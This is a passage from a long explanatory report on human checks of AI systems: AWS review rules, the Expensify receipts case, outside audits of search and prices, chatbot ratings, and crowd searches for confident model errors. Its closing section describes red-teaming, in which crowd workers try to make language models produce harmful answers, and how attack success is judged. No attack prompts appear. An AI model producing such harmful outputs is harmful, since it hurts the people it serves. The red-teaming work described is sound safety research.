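| All those below 90, and a random 5% of the rest | 1,450 | 200 | 4 or 5 |

The low-confidence rule finds far more errors for the money, so a company that only wants to correct as many as possible should start there. But the rule misses all 90 errors that the model made with high confidence, and a company using only this rule would not know they existed. If an update to the model tripled those confident errors to 270, reviewers working under the low-confidence rule would still find 200 errors. In the 5% sample of confident verdicts, the number found would rise from four or five to 13 or 14.

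Sampling shows that confident errors exist and roughly how common they are, but it corrects only the ones in the sample. In the original example, about 85 would remain. Sampling also works poorly when confident errors are very rare. If there were only nine, a 5% sample would miss all of them 63% of the time. This is one reason researchers have tried paying people to search for them.

A customer can combine the two kinds of condition by requiring an output to meet both or either. If it must meet both, people see only a random share of the low-confidence outputs, which saves money but means they never see a confident error. If either is enough, people can see all the low-confidence outputs and some of the confident ones. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* gives an example of this second kind, which sends people every nudity label scored below 60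 and 5% of those scored above 90, but none scored between 60 and 90. The code in the matching example for forms mistakenly requires a field's confidence to be below 90, where the explanation says above 90. Even if a customer got the code to run, it would leave out the fields that Textract was surest about.

In image moderation, Rekognition gives a confidence score to each label it returns, not to the photograph as a whole. If it misses nudity and returns no label, a confidence condition has no score to test. For forms, AWS has a separate condition that triggers a review when Textract cannot find an important field. AWS lists no such condition for images, so a nude photograph that Rekognition missed would reach a reviewer only through random sampling.

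A confidence rule makes false alarms easier to catch if it covers high scores as well as low ones. Another of AWS's examples sends human reviewers every label scored 75 or higher. Under that rule, reviewers could correct the label on a statue that Rekognition had confidently labelled as nudity, but they would have to look at every picture it labelled with that much confidence.

The service makes the same choice about whether to send an input for review each time it receives that input under the same settings. If the shop resubmits a set of old test photographs, reviewers will therefore not get a fresh sample.

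### What ended on 30 September 2026

Augmented AI lost its Mechanical Turk workers but did not close. Some reports describe it as closed, possibly because of Amazon's wording. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) first states that the closure "also applies to" Ground Truth and Augmented AI, then specifies that customers can no longer choose the Mechanical Turk worker type when they create labelling jobs or review workflows.

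AWS's current documentation supports the narrower reading. Augmented AI (A2I) stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, but AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I* confirms that existing customers can continue to use it as normal. The service is also absent from the November 2026 version of AWS's *Services in Sunset*, a list of services that AWS has scheduled to end. Existing customers can still use the activation conditions, with their own employees or a contractor's staff as reviewers.

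It is uncertain how long this will last, since Mechanical Turk's users had a similar assurance. AWS says it typically gives customers 12 months' notice before ending a service, but Mechanical Turk's users got about a month.

### Personal data and the Expensify receipts

In November 2017, Rochelle LaPlante, a Mechanical Turk worker, was looking through the available tasks when she found some that showed other people's receipts. These tasks came from Expensify, whose SmartScan feature promised to read receipts automatically, and they asked workers to type in the amount the customer had paid. One receipt was from Uber and showed the passenger's name and the pick-up and drop-off addresses. Another was an invoice from a hotel in Riyadh with the guest's name, bank account number and bar bill. According to Quartz's *Startup Expensify's smart scanning technology used humans hired on Amazon Mechanical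 Turk*, another person reported seeing boarding passes, medical receipts and signatures.

LaPlante complained on Twitter, and Expensify's chief executive, David Barrett, responded with two blog posts. Barrett said the company had used Mechanical Turk as early as 2009, replaced it with a private workforce in 2012, and brought it back to test a new feature that would let client companies recruit their own teams of transcribers there. He presented the feature as an improvement in privacy.

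According to Big Tech Question (2017), on 15 November Expensify began to route through Mechanical Turk 10% of the receipts from non-paying users that needed human review, but at first only its own staff could work on them. On 22 November it opened the tasks to anyone on the platform, and workers noticed the next day. Barrett said this open phase involved hundreds of receipts, which belonged to three Expensify employees.

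Expensify's figures for the number of people affected do not agree. Barrett wrote that the receipts belonged to less than 0.00004% of users. That would be fewer than two of Expensify's 4.5 million users, which does not fit with three employees. Business Insider reported that the company also gave a figure of 1 in 25,000 customers. That is 0.00004 as a decimal, so Barrett may have added a percent sign by mistake. If so, about 180 users' receipts went through Mechanical Turk, most of them presumably in the phase when only staff could see them.

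Barrett also argued that receipts contain nothing important and that people throw them away because they are "literally garbage". That argument is hard to accept for an invoice with a bank account number on it. Expensify later abandoned the project. In 2018, a customer posting as "case" raised the matter on the company's forum in *Why was the Amazon Mechanical Turk blog post deleted?*, and an employee replied that people had been uncomfortable with the use of Mechanical Turk. Expensify had removed the post because it made customers worry that the practice was continuing.

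Expensify explained the test only after a worker had exposed it. Companies have little reason to volunteer such failures, so the small number on record is poor evidence that they were rare. LaPlante said that other receipt apps also used Mechanical Turk, and The Outline's *Strangers are looking at your data for pennies* describes a CrowdFlower case that Motherboard reported in 2015. Workers were paid one cent per ten recordings to compare voice commands given to Samsung phones with the software's transcriptions. This was oversight in the full sense, because people were checking a model's output, and they had to listen to what customers had said to do it.

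AWS launched Augmented AI after the Expensify test. The service's rule against showing personal information to Mechanical Turk workers would have barred both the receipts and any recordings that identified the speaker. But AWS's instructions include no step in which anyone inspects the data, so the rule depended on customers being honest and careful. A company that believed receipts were harmless could have made the required declaration and sent them.

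Customers who followed the rule could not send open crowds much of the work for which AWS advertised the service. AWS's examples of activation conditions concern employees' names, pay dates and gross pay, and its standard example of a document that needs human review is a scanned mortgage application. Open crowds could not check any of these with the personal details left in. The rule also excluded medical records, identity checks, private messages, and chatbot conversations in which users had identified themselves. A wrong decision in any of these cases can seriously harm someone.

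The crowd could still review product photographs, public posts that did not identify anyone, and general translations. Twitter's search spikes were also fairly safe for privacy, because a term that thousands of people are typing reveals little about any one of them. AWS allowed nudity, but customers had to declare whether their data contained any, and if it did, AWS might restrict which workers could see the task. A shop checking for nudity might therefore have had fewer reviewers than the platform's size suggested.

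Removing personal details first can make some of this material usable. Expensify needed only the total, so in principle it could have shown workers just that part of the receipt. But software has to find the total before it can crop the image, and the receipts that need human review are likely to include those where the software couldn't find it. For other decisions, such as whether a selfie matches a driver's photograph, workers have to judge the personal information itself.

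AWS directed customers with confidential data to contractors rather than crowd workers. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs* lists its requirements for these firms: a yearly security audit, non-disclosure agreements with employees, controlled entry to the work site, and software that blocked copying. They also had to prohibit remote access to customers' data, which ruled out the usual crowd arrangement of people working on their own computers at home. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some contractors let staff work remotely, but they needed a customer's explicit consent before handling its data that way.

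## Outside audits and public ratings of AI systems with recruited participants

Amazon's customers and Twitter checked systems they ran themselves. A researcher, journalist or regulator who suspects that somebody else's system treats people unfairly usually cannot see its code or records, but can pay people to use the system and report what it shows them. These recruits bring their own accounts, locations and years of past behaviour, and a system may respond to any of these in ways that a new test account would not reveal.

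### Five ways to audit a system from outside

Biased rankings are older than the web. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights with many airlines. Its staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they arranged the ranking to favour American's own flights. Agents and competitors saw that the top flight was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

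Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, tell this story and ask what outsiders can do without such an order. Their model is the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In one common version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different names and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs for auditing online systems:

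| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's code | Companies keep code secret, and it may not show how the system behaves with real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks people what the system showed them in normal use | People misremember, and the auditor does not control what they did |
| Scraping audit | Has a program send many requests and save the answers | This often breaks the site's terms of service and may break the law |
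| Sock puppet audit | Has programs pose as users, often with false accounts | The legal risks are similar, and the accounts feed false data into the system |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays people to carry out set actions and save the results | Recruits cost money and may not include the people the system treats badly |

They considered the crowdsourced audit the most promising because a platform like Mechanical Turk could supply hundreds of people, while a few research assistants could not run enough tests. They also saw less legal risk in it. As they read US law in 2014, researchers risked prosecution if their software posed as a user, but probably not if they paid a person to do the same thing, a difference they called absurd. An auditor today would need newer legal advice.

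Participants who use their own accounts show what the system does with real histories, but only for the kinds of people who signed up for the audit. They could instead pretend to be somebody else, as secret shoppers do. That would let an auditor study sensitive subjects such as illness without exposing anybody's own records, but it would put false data into the system.

Regulators may have more options. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, described six methods for inspecting online platforms, including direct access to code. It warned that each suits different questions and has its own limits.

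### Personalised search results

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) measured how often Google gave people different results because of who they were. Comparing two people's results would not have been enough, because Google constantly updates its index, its data centres can hold different versions, and it tests changes on some users. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, they got results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after ten minutes.

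They separated personalisation from these other causes as follows:

1. They paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States $2 each. The workers logged in to their own Google accounts and sent their browser traffic through the researchers' server.
2. A web page automatically ran 80 searches in each worker's browser.
3. For every search, the server had two fresh Google accounts run the same search at the same time. It sent all three searches to the same Google address, so that different data centres could not explain the differences.
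4. The researchers compared the worker's results with those of the fresh accounts, and the two fresh accounts' results with each other.

The two fresh accounts had almost no history, so differences between them measured random variation. If they differed in 5% of results, for example, and a worker's results differed from theirs in 15%, personalisation would account for about 10 percentage points. The actual gap averaged 11.7 points across all positions on the page and was smaller near the top than near the bottom. This method gives an overall rate of personalisation, but it cannot show whether Google personalised any particular result.

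Results varied most for searches about companies and politics, such as "gap", "home depot" and "human rights", and least for factual and health searches such as "what is gout". Many of the differences concerned location. Workers saw different branches of the same shop even though all their searches reached Google from one IP address, presumably because Google used data it already had about each worker. Fresh accounts at that address did not get these results, which is a good reason to recruit real people.

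To find out what caused personalisation, Hannak and colleagues made fake accounts that differed in one feature at a time and ran 120 searches from each every day for a week. Only being logged in and the computer's location had a measurable effect, not age, gender, browser or a history of searches, clicks or website visits. The researchers were surprised that history made no difference and suggested that Google might use it only for a few minutes. A week of automated browsing may also have been a poor substitute for years of real use. Fake accounts can identify a cause, but only one that the auditor has thought to test. This is rarely possible with real accounts, which can show that results vary, because the auditor doesn't know everything in their past.

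The 11.7-point figure is a lower bound because workers had to use an unencrypted connection, on which Google switched off some personalisation. It also comes from a fairly young group of 200 people in late 2012. Hannak and colleagues warned that such findings might soon go out of date because search engines keep changing. Members of the research group later audited Google's results for political searches in Robertson, Lazer and Wilson's *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*.

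Differences between people's search results do not by themselves prove personalisation, since even identical accounts get different results. The comparison between identical accounts therefore matters when a company disputes an audit. In 2018, the search engine DuckDuckGo had 87 US adults search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time. It reported large differences and attributed them to personalisation. Google replied that search personalisation was mostly a myth, according to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*. DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result because it competes with Google.

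### Online prices

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), used a similar method to look for price discrimination and price steering. Price discrimination means showing people different prices for the same item. Price steering means showing them different products, or the same products in a different order, so that some people see more expensive ones first. More than 300 Mechanical Turk workers took part, for $1 a task. The study covered 20 searches on each of ten general retail sites and six travel sites.

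Each experiment again included a duplicate request, because two identical customers may well see different things. Shops often run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to different visitors. To test whether a shop treats Firefox and Safari users differently, for example, the researchers would send two identical requests from Firefox and one from Safari. If the two Firefox requests produce different prices as often as Firefox and Safari do, the browser is not the cause.

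The study's abstract reports some form of personalisation on nine of the 16 sites, while its introduction reports it on eight sites for real users and seven for fake accounts. The researchers wrote in TechCentral that real users saw different prices at Home Depot, Sears and five travel sites, and that Sears also varied the order of its products.

Fake accounts helped explain some of this. Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered members lower hotel prices, and Home Depot and Travelocity changed the results for people on mobile devices. Expedia and Hotels.com ran A/B tests that steered some visitors towards more expensive hotels. One of the researchers told Science News (2014) that Expedia had confirmed its test. This is unusually good support for an audit, because the company knew what its own system was doing. Fake accounts identified a cause at seven sites, but Sears was not one of them, so recruiting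 real people revealed a difference there that the researchers could not explain.

Personalisation is not always unfair, and many shops give discounts to members. Priceline changed the order of hotels based on which ones a person had clicked on or booked, but the order was unrelated to price, so the researchers did not count it as steering. Northeastern University's *Study: some online shoppers pay more than others* (2014) reports that most of the experiments found neither steering nor discrimination.

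Hannak and colleagues chose the searches themselves and could have missed problems elsewhere. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) argues more generally that audits run by experts, outside everyday use, often miss serious problems. In *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), users installed a browser extension called $heriff and picked the products whose prices they wanted to check, and the software collected the prices. A three-month trial found price differences on both well-known and obscure sites. Products that users find suspicious are not a random sample, however, so the results cannot show how common price discrimination is.

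After the 2014 price study, the researchers contacted six companies about their findings, but they could not make the companies change anything or know what the sites would do the following month. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in another work called *Auditing Algorithms*, describe constant change as one of the main difficulties in studying what algorithms show people. Sandvig and colleagues wanted legal protection for audits in the public interest and funding for an organisation to audit platforms routinely. Regular audits would reveal changes over time, but somebody would still need the authority to require companies to fix the problems.

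### A method for developers

Developers already have that authority over their own systems. Kyriakou and Otterbacher (2024), in *Modular oversight methodology*, propose a way for them to find out what a varied crowd thinks of a system's behaviour. In one of their examples, a developer is considering an outside service that writes short descriptions of photographs of people, for use in software that helps to choose job candidates. The method has five phases:

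1. **Preparation.** The developer and other interested parties, whom the framework calls overseers, agree on the values and laws the service should respect. They choose the platforms, the number of workers, the pay and the personal characteristics that matter. They also write the task and connect the service to the platforms.
2. **Recruitment.** They start recruiting and paying workers with the chosen characteristics, and keep checking who has joined.
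3. **Inspection.** Workers judge the service's output, for instance whether it describes darker-skinned people in stereotyped ways. The overseers watch the answers come in and can recruit different people if necessary.
4. **Review.** The overseers analyse the answers. If these are too few or come from too narrow a group, they return to recruitment.
5. **Decision.** The overseers decide whether the service has a problem. The developer can then work around it or choose another service.

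The relevant characteristics may be visible, such as age, or less visible, such as values and experience. Kyriakou and Otterbacher cite research on an algorithm for bail decisions, which found that people who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair to use a defendant's juvenile criminal record than people who had not.

It is not yet known how well the method works. Kyriakou and Otterbacher present it as a conceptual framework and did not investigate whether it is effective or could scale. They also have no established list of characteristics to recruit for. Some platforms have few workers in certain groups or do not record the information needed to find them.

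Another risk is that a developer can keep recruiting new groups of workers until one misses a real problem. If each group has an 80% chance of detecting the problem, a developer who tries up to three groups will get a favourable result 49% of the time (1 − 0.8^3). Deciding beforehand how many people to recruit, and reporting every round, would prevent this. Workers also have no vote in the final phase, so the developer can use the service despite their objections.

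### Ratings of public chatbots

Many questions about a chatbot, such as whether it handled an argument about religion well, have no correct answer to check against, so the ratings may depend on who gives them. Two large studies recruited people through Prolific to find out how much the choice of raters matters.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with chatbots in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on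 average.

Kirk and colleagues combined the ratings by treating them as contests between pairs of models and calculating how often each model beat each of the others. They then imagined a person moving from model to model, more often towards the winners, and scored each model by the share of time this person would spend with it. Beating a strong model therefore raises a model's score more than beating a weak one.

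The ranking varied with who took part and what they discussed. Compared with its overall position, llama-7b was seven places lower among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher among those from Africa. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, while claude-2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Random samples of 100 participants drawn by Kirk and colleagues did not reliably separate the top ten models, so a model's rank could easily shift several places in a small regional group.

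They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, the model chosen by 100 white participants tended to score better with the whole population than the model chosen by 100 representative participants, but worse with non-white people. Average satisfaction can therefore rise while a minority becomes less satisfied. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when people saw it with three others.

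The newer study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), describes HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 participants in the United States and United Kingdom. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots side by side. After at least three messages, the participant picked the better chatbot, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall.

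Petrova and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical model of how people choose. If d is chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B, and t measures how readily people declare ties, the chance that A wins is

e^d ÷ (e^d + e^(−d) + t)

Replacing the numerator with t gives the chance of a tie, and replacing it with e^(−d) gives the chance that B wins. With d = 0.5 and t = 0.25, A wins 66% of the time, B wins 24% and they tie 10%. The advantage d depends on the two chatbots' general appeal and on adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

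The researchers then weighted the adjustments to match each group's share of the population. Suppose younger people make up 60% of a sample and 70% of them prefer A, while only 40% of the older people do. A wins with 58% of the sample. If younger people are only 30% of the population, the weighted figure is 49%, and A loses. Weighting cannot correct for differences that census figures on age, ethnicity and politics don't capture. For example, older people who do paid studies online may be more comfortable with chatbots than others their age. PRISM has a similar limit. Although it included samples matched to the US and UK populations, its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

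Age made the most difference to model rankings in HUMAINE. On average, a model's position in an age group differed from its overall position by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth across the same age groups. Many models lower in the ranking were too close to separate, so small changes in preference could move them several places, and the averages probably overstate the disagreement.

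All three HUMAINE authors work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of varied sample they conclude developers need. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis. Oxford researchers led PRISM's data collection and analysis and also found that rankings depended on who took part, which gives HUMAINE some outside support. But the shifts they describe were between regions, so they don't confirm HUMAINE's finding about age. The two studies are also connected, because Kirk and colleagues thank Andrew Gordon, a HUMAINE author, for his advice as a Prolific consultant.

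Prolific updates the HUMAINE ranking as new models appear, so it stays current longer than a single audit. Developers can still ignore it, and a high position does not mean that a model is accurate. Participants ranked Google's gemini-2.5-pro first, but it was 13th on HELM, a collection of standard tests of models' abilities.

The ratings are weakest on safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked for an overall winner. Most participants had been looking for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, and such conversations may never lead a chatbot to do anything dangerous. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with situations designed to reveal differences, such as sensitive topics and requests for high-stakes advice.

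## Experiments in which crowds searched for a model's errors

Ordinary use may never reveal a system's worst failures, so some researchers have paid people to search for them. The hardest errors to find are those a model makes with high confidence, which researchers call unknown unknowns. Rules that flag only low-confidence outputs for review miss these errors, and random checks catch few of them.

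*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) used an example to show how few of a model's misses reviewers find by checking random pages. Suppose a firm uses a model to keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. About 0.1% of pages contain it, and the model is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages includes about 20 hateful ones, of which the model misses one. To find that page, reviewers have to read all 20,000, and they also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the model wrongly flagged.

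A firm is unlikely to learn that its model failed to flag a hateful page unless a crowd searches for such errors, because nobody else reports them. A bank that misses a fraudulent payment, by contrast, usually hears from the customer.

### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that a model would misclassify. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses they submitted and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the model had misclassified. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page contained.

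The first version worked poorly because workers had to wait minutes or hours to find out whether they had succeeded, so they could not tell what kinds of pages the model got wrong. The researchers changed the system to show the model's classification immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the model had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the model had misclassified all of them.

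The researchers responded by splitting the job into two tasks. One asked only for offensive pages that the model had passed, and the other only for harmless pages that it had flagged. They also tied the bonus to the model's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for a page that the model misjudged with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less if its confidence was only 75%. A page that the model judged correctly but with little confidence, such as 60%, earned a small bonus.

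They tested this version on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. For comparison, student interns checked a random sample spread evenly across the model's confidence scores. Such a sample contains more errors than a purely random one because it includes more pages that were hard for the model to classify. For adult content, the students found errors in 16% of the pages they checked, while more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted were errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

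The workers also found worse errors than those in the students' sample, most of which were near misses. In about a quarter of the errors the workers found, the model had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. These errors made up 6 or 7 of every 100 pages submitted.

Attenberg and colleagues trained new models on the errors to test whether the workers had found only isolated errors. A model trained on some of the errors the workers found did fairly well on the rest, which suggests that the original classifier was failing on whole types of page. The same model did badly on the errors from the students' sample, and a model trained on the students' sample did badly on the errors the workers found. The two methods therefore seem to find different errors, and a firm could reasonably pay for both.

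These results don't show how common the errors were. The 27% is a proportion of pages that people chose because they expected the model to fail, and it would rise if workers got better at choosing them. It also leaves out the effort of searching, much of which fell on the workers. They could see the model's classification before submitting a page and drop any page that had not fooled it, and the researchers don't report how long people looked for each success. The experiment does show that untrained people can find serious errors in a model that does well on standard tests.

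### From single errors to patterns

A developer with a list of bad pages still has to work out what they have in common. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) described Pandora, a set of tools that links a system's failures to features of its inputs. They tried it on a system that captions photographs in three stages. A detector lists the objects and actions in the picture, a language model turns the list into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a third component picks the caption that fits best.

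The researchers took 1,000 random images from a standard collection. Crowd workers judged whether each caption would be satisfactory for describing the picture to a visually impaired person. They also corrected the detector's list. Pandora then grouped the images by topic and built a decision tree for each group. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the picture contains a person standing, that ends in a prediction, in this case whether people will find the caption satisfactory. These are the results for five of the 30 topics:

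| Topic | Captions that workers found satisfactory | Tree's predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Snowboarding | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Kitchens | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| Men, with phones, ties or hats | 45.5% | 67.5% |

The first column gives a baseline for the second. Predicting that every baseball caption would be satisfactory would be right 80% of the time, so the tree adds 10 percentage points. For trains it adds almost nothing. Across all topics, workers found 57.8% of captions satisfactory, so a single tree for the whole collection, which was right 59.7% of the time, was barely better than always guessing "satisfactory". Separate trees for each topic were right 75.6% of the time, so captions evidently go wrong for different reasons in different kinds of picture.

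Some of those reasons would be hard to guess. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained one. Captions for kitchen images often failed when somebody was standing, because workers preferred a caption that said what the person was doing, such as cooking. Satisfaction with baseball captions was 80.0% when Pandora grouped images by the workers' corrected lists, but 62.8% when it grouped them by the words the detector reported. This suggested that the detector was reporting baseball in images of other things.

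Trees built from the system's own data, such as the detector's confidence scores, were at least as accurate as those built from the workers' lists. A developer could therefore use the first kind to predict some failures while the system is running, without paying people to look at the new pictures. But people must first judge enough captions to train the trees, and they don't always agree on which captions are satisfactory. On average, 84.1% of workers agreed with the majority verdict on a caption.

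Because the 1,000 images were a random sample, Pandora's percentages estimate how often the system fails on pictures from that collection. But the sample will contain few examples of any rare failure. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) started with errors that people had found and used software to look for more. In their method, Patterned Beat the Machine, people identify patterns in a model's confident errors. The researchers then train a second classifier to recognise those patterns and run it on a larger collection.

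In the online shop example, workers might notice that the shop's model confidently mistakes statues for nude people. A second classifier would then search the shop's other photographs for statues. This could turn a handful of examples into hundreds, which would help to measure how often the model fails on statues or to retrain it. But the second classifier can make mistakes too, and it will search only for patterns people have already noticed.

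Software can also do the first search. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) describes an algorithm that divides a model's inputs into groups and checks more inputs from the groups where errors keep turning up. The algorithm doesn't require knowledge of how the model works. Han, Dong and Demartini argue in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021) that such a search would miss errors scattered thinly across many groups. They also doubt that crowds can make or find pictures that fool an image model, which is harder than finding a web page or writing a sentence.

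In Han and colleagues' own method, people only describe pictures. If the model treats two pictures as similar but people describe them very differently, the model may be missing something. The researchers tested this by training a model on three kinds of object and testing it on six. One such model, trained without pictures of aeroplanes, labelled an aeroplane as a bird with a confidence of 0.999. The software picked out the most suspicious cases, the researchers added these to the training data with correct labels, and the process was repeated. The model improved and became less confident about its remaining mistakes, so an ordinary confidence rule could catch more of them.

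This was an easier test than a developer would face, because the researchers had created the gaps themselves by removing three kinds of object. They also reused existing captions of the pictures by Mechanical Turk workers instead of running a new crowd task. *What Should You Know?* takes a related approach to models that recognise scenes. People describe what a model should know about a scene in one group of tasks and what it has actually learned in another, so that a developer can see the difference.

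### Failure reports on an eyeglasses detector

Users of a system may notice why it fails before its developers do. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) wanted to collect these observations the way software companies collect bug reports. They define a failure report as a short description, in a user's own words, of how or why a model went wrong. A developer needs many failure reports to tell a pattern from a one-off mistake, whereas one bug report can be enough to find a fault in ordinary software.

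Their example is a camera at passport control that has to detect whether a traveller is wearing glasses. They trained a model on more than 160,000 photographs of celebrities, and it was over 99% accurate. In their scenario, travellers whom the model had misjudged would write the reports at the photo kiosk, but in the experiment Mechanical Turk workers stood in for them. Each worker saw three photographs that the model had got wrong and explained why they thought it had failed. A typical explanation was that the glasses had no rims and reflected the light. The task took about five minutes and paid $1. The researchers collected 163 reports for about $54 before Amazon's fee.

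The workers therefore only explained failures that the researchers had already found. The researchers could choose the photographs only because they had the correct answers, which a developer usually lacks for a system in use. Real travellers would know whether they were wearing glasses and could report kinds of failure that the original photographs did not include. But travellers in a hurry may not bother to write anything, whereas the workers were paid to.

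To make sense of the reports, Cabrera and colleagues built a program called Deblinder. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts key phrases from the reports and counts how often each occurs.
2. It converts each phrase into a list of 300 numbers that reflects how people use the words, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. It squeezes these lists into two dimensions and draws a map. "Frames" and "rims" appear close together, with "hat" and "helmet" somewhere else, and common phrases are larger.
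4. The developer clicks on a phrase to read the reports behind it, then gathers those that seem to describe the same problem under a heading such as "clear frames".
5. The developer tests this hypothesis by finding new photographs that fit the description, or by editing an old one, for example to darken the frames, and running the model again.

The last step matters because the reports cover only failures. Even if many of them mention clear frames, the model may still get most people with clear frames right. Workers can also be wrong about the cause. If everyone in the failed photographs who had clear frames also wore them low on the nose, the position could be the real problem.

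Ten practitioners tried Deblinder on the 163 reports, in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two were developers at software companies, and all had at least three years' experience in machine learning. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, five with dark or tinted lenses, and four with something covering the eyes. Eight got their ideas from the map, while the other two started with their own. One was impressed by the reports and said "there's no way this is Turker data".

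The overlap suggests that the program brings out the main themes in a set of reports, but the study had no comparison group. Practitioners who only looked through the failed photographs might also have noticed the thin rims.

The retraining experiment is stronger evidence, because it did have a comparison. Cabrera and colleagues trained three versions of the model, each on random samples of various sizes from the celebrity photographs plus some extra pictures:

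- The first version got 600 more photographs from the same collection.
- The second got 644 ordinary pictures from the web of people with and without glasses.
- The third got 673 pictures from the web that matched the practitioners' suspicions, such as people with clear glasses or partly covered faces.

Cabrera and colleagues scored each version on F1, which combines the share of people with glasses whom a model detects and the share of its detections that are correct. The third version did best at almost every sample size. The second also consistently beat the first, so some of the improvement came from adding pictures from a new source. Only the third version's advantage over the second can be credited to the reports and how the practitioners used them. They show these gains as curves and give no single figure. The gains shrank as the training sample grew, probably because a few hundred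 pictures make little difference among tens of thousands.

Cabrera and colleagues also collected 55 reports on a system that wrote captions for pictures of animals. For this system, they asked workers how the caption was wrong, since a caption can fail in many ways. The reports showed that the system often described standing dogs as running or holding a frisbee.

Both tasks suit ordinary people, who can see at once that somebody is wearing glasses or that a dog has no frisbee. The practitioners thought this ability to recognise mistakes was the main condition for using failure reports. They expected the method to work for detecting pedestrians but not for financial data or electronic signals, where most people could not recognise a mistake. Radiologists could write useful reports about a model that reads X-rays, but a requester would have to recruit them as specialists.

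### Testing language models for harmful outputs

Companies that build language models use a similar search, called red-teaming, to find harmful answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had 324 crowd workers, most of them from Mechanical Turk, make 38,961 attempts to elicit such answers. After each conversation, the worker rated their success at making the model "say something bad" on a five-point scale.

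Because people may judge their own success generously or harshly, the researchers had three other reviewers rate 1,000 of the attempts. Half were on a model that had only been given written instructions to behave well, and half were on a model trained with human feedback. Agreement among the four raters, including the person who had made the attempt, was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.32. If raters used all five points equally often, two of them would choose the same point about 46% of the time. Standard kappa treats a difference of one point as complete disagreement, which lowers the figure. But even when the researchers left out the rating by the person who had made the attempt and reduced the others to yes or no, kappa rose only to 0.55.

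A developer can still use such a test to find failures. If three people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, someone who knows the policy can read it and decide. Disagreement is a bigger problem for comparisons, such as a claim that attacks succeed half as often against one model as against another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight methods of judging harm to the same answers. The choice of method and cutoff for "harmful" changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer. The experiment covered only two models and one set of English prompts, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

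Success rates also depend on the testers' skill and persistence, so a low rate may reflect the testers rather than the model. Some testers also hold back. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 experienced testers wrote descriptions of imaginary users and worked from them. They were more reluctant to push a conversation towards harmful content when they wrote in the first person. Developers are interested in having AI models do this work, partly to reduce costs and partly out of concern for testers who see too much disturbing material.

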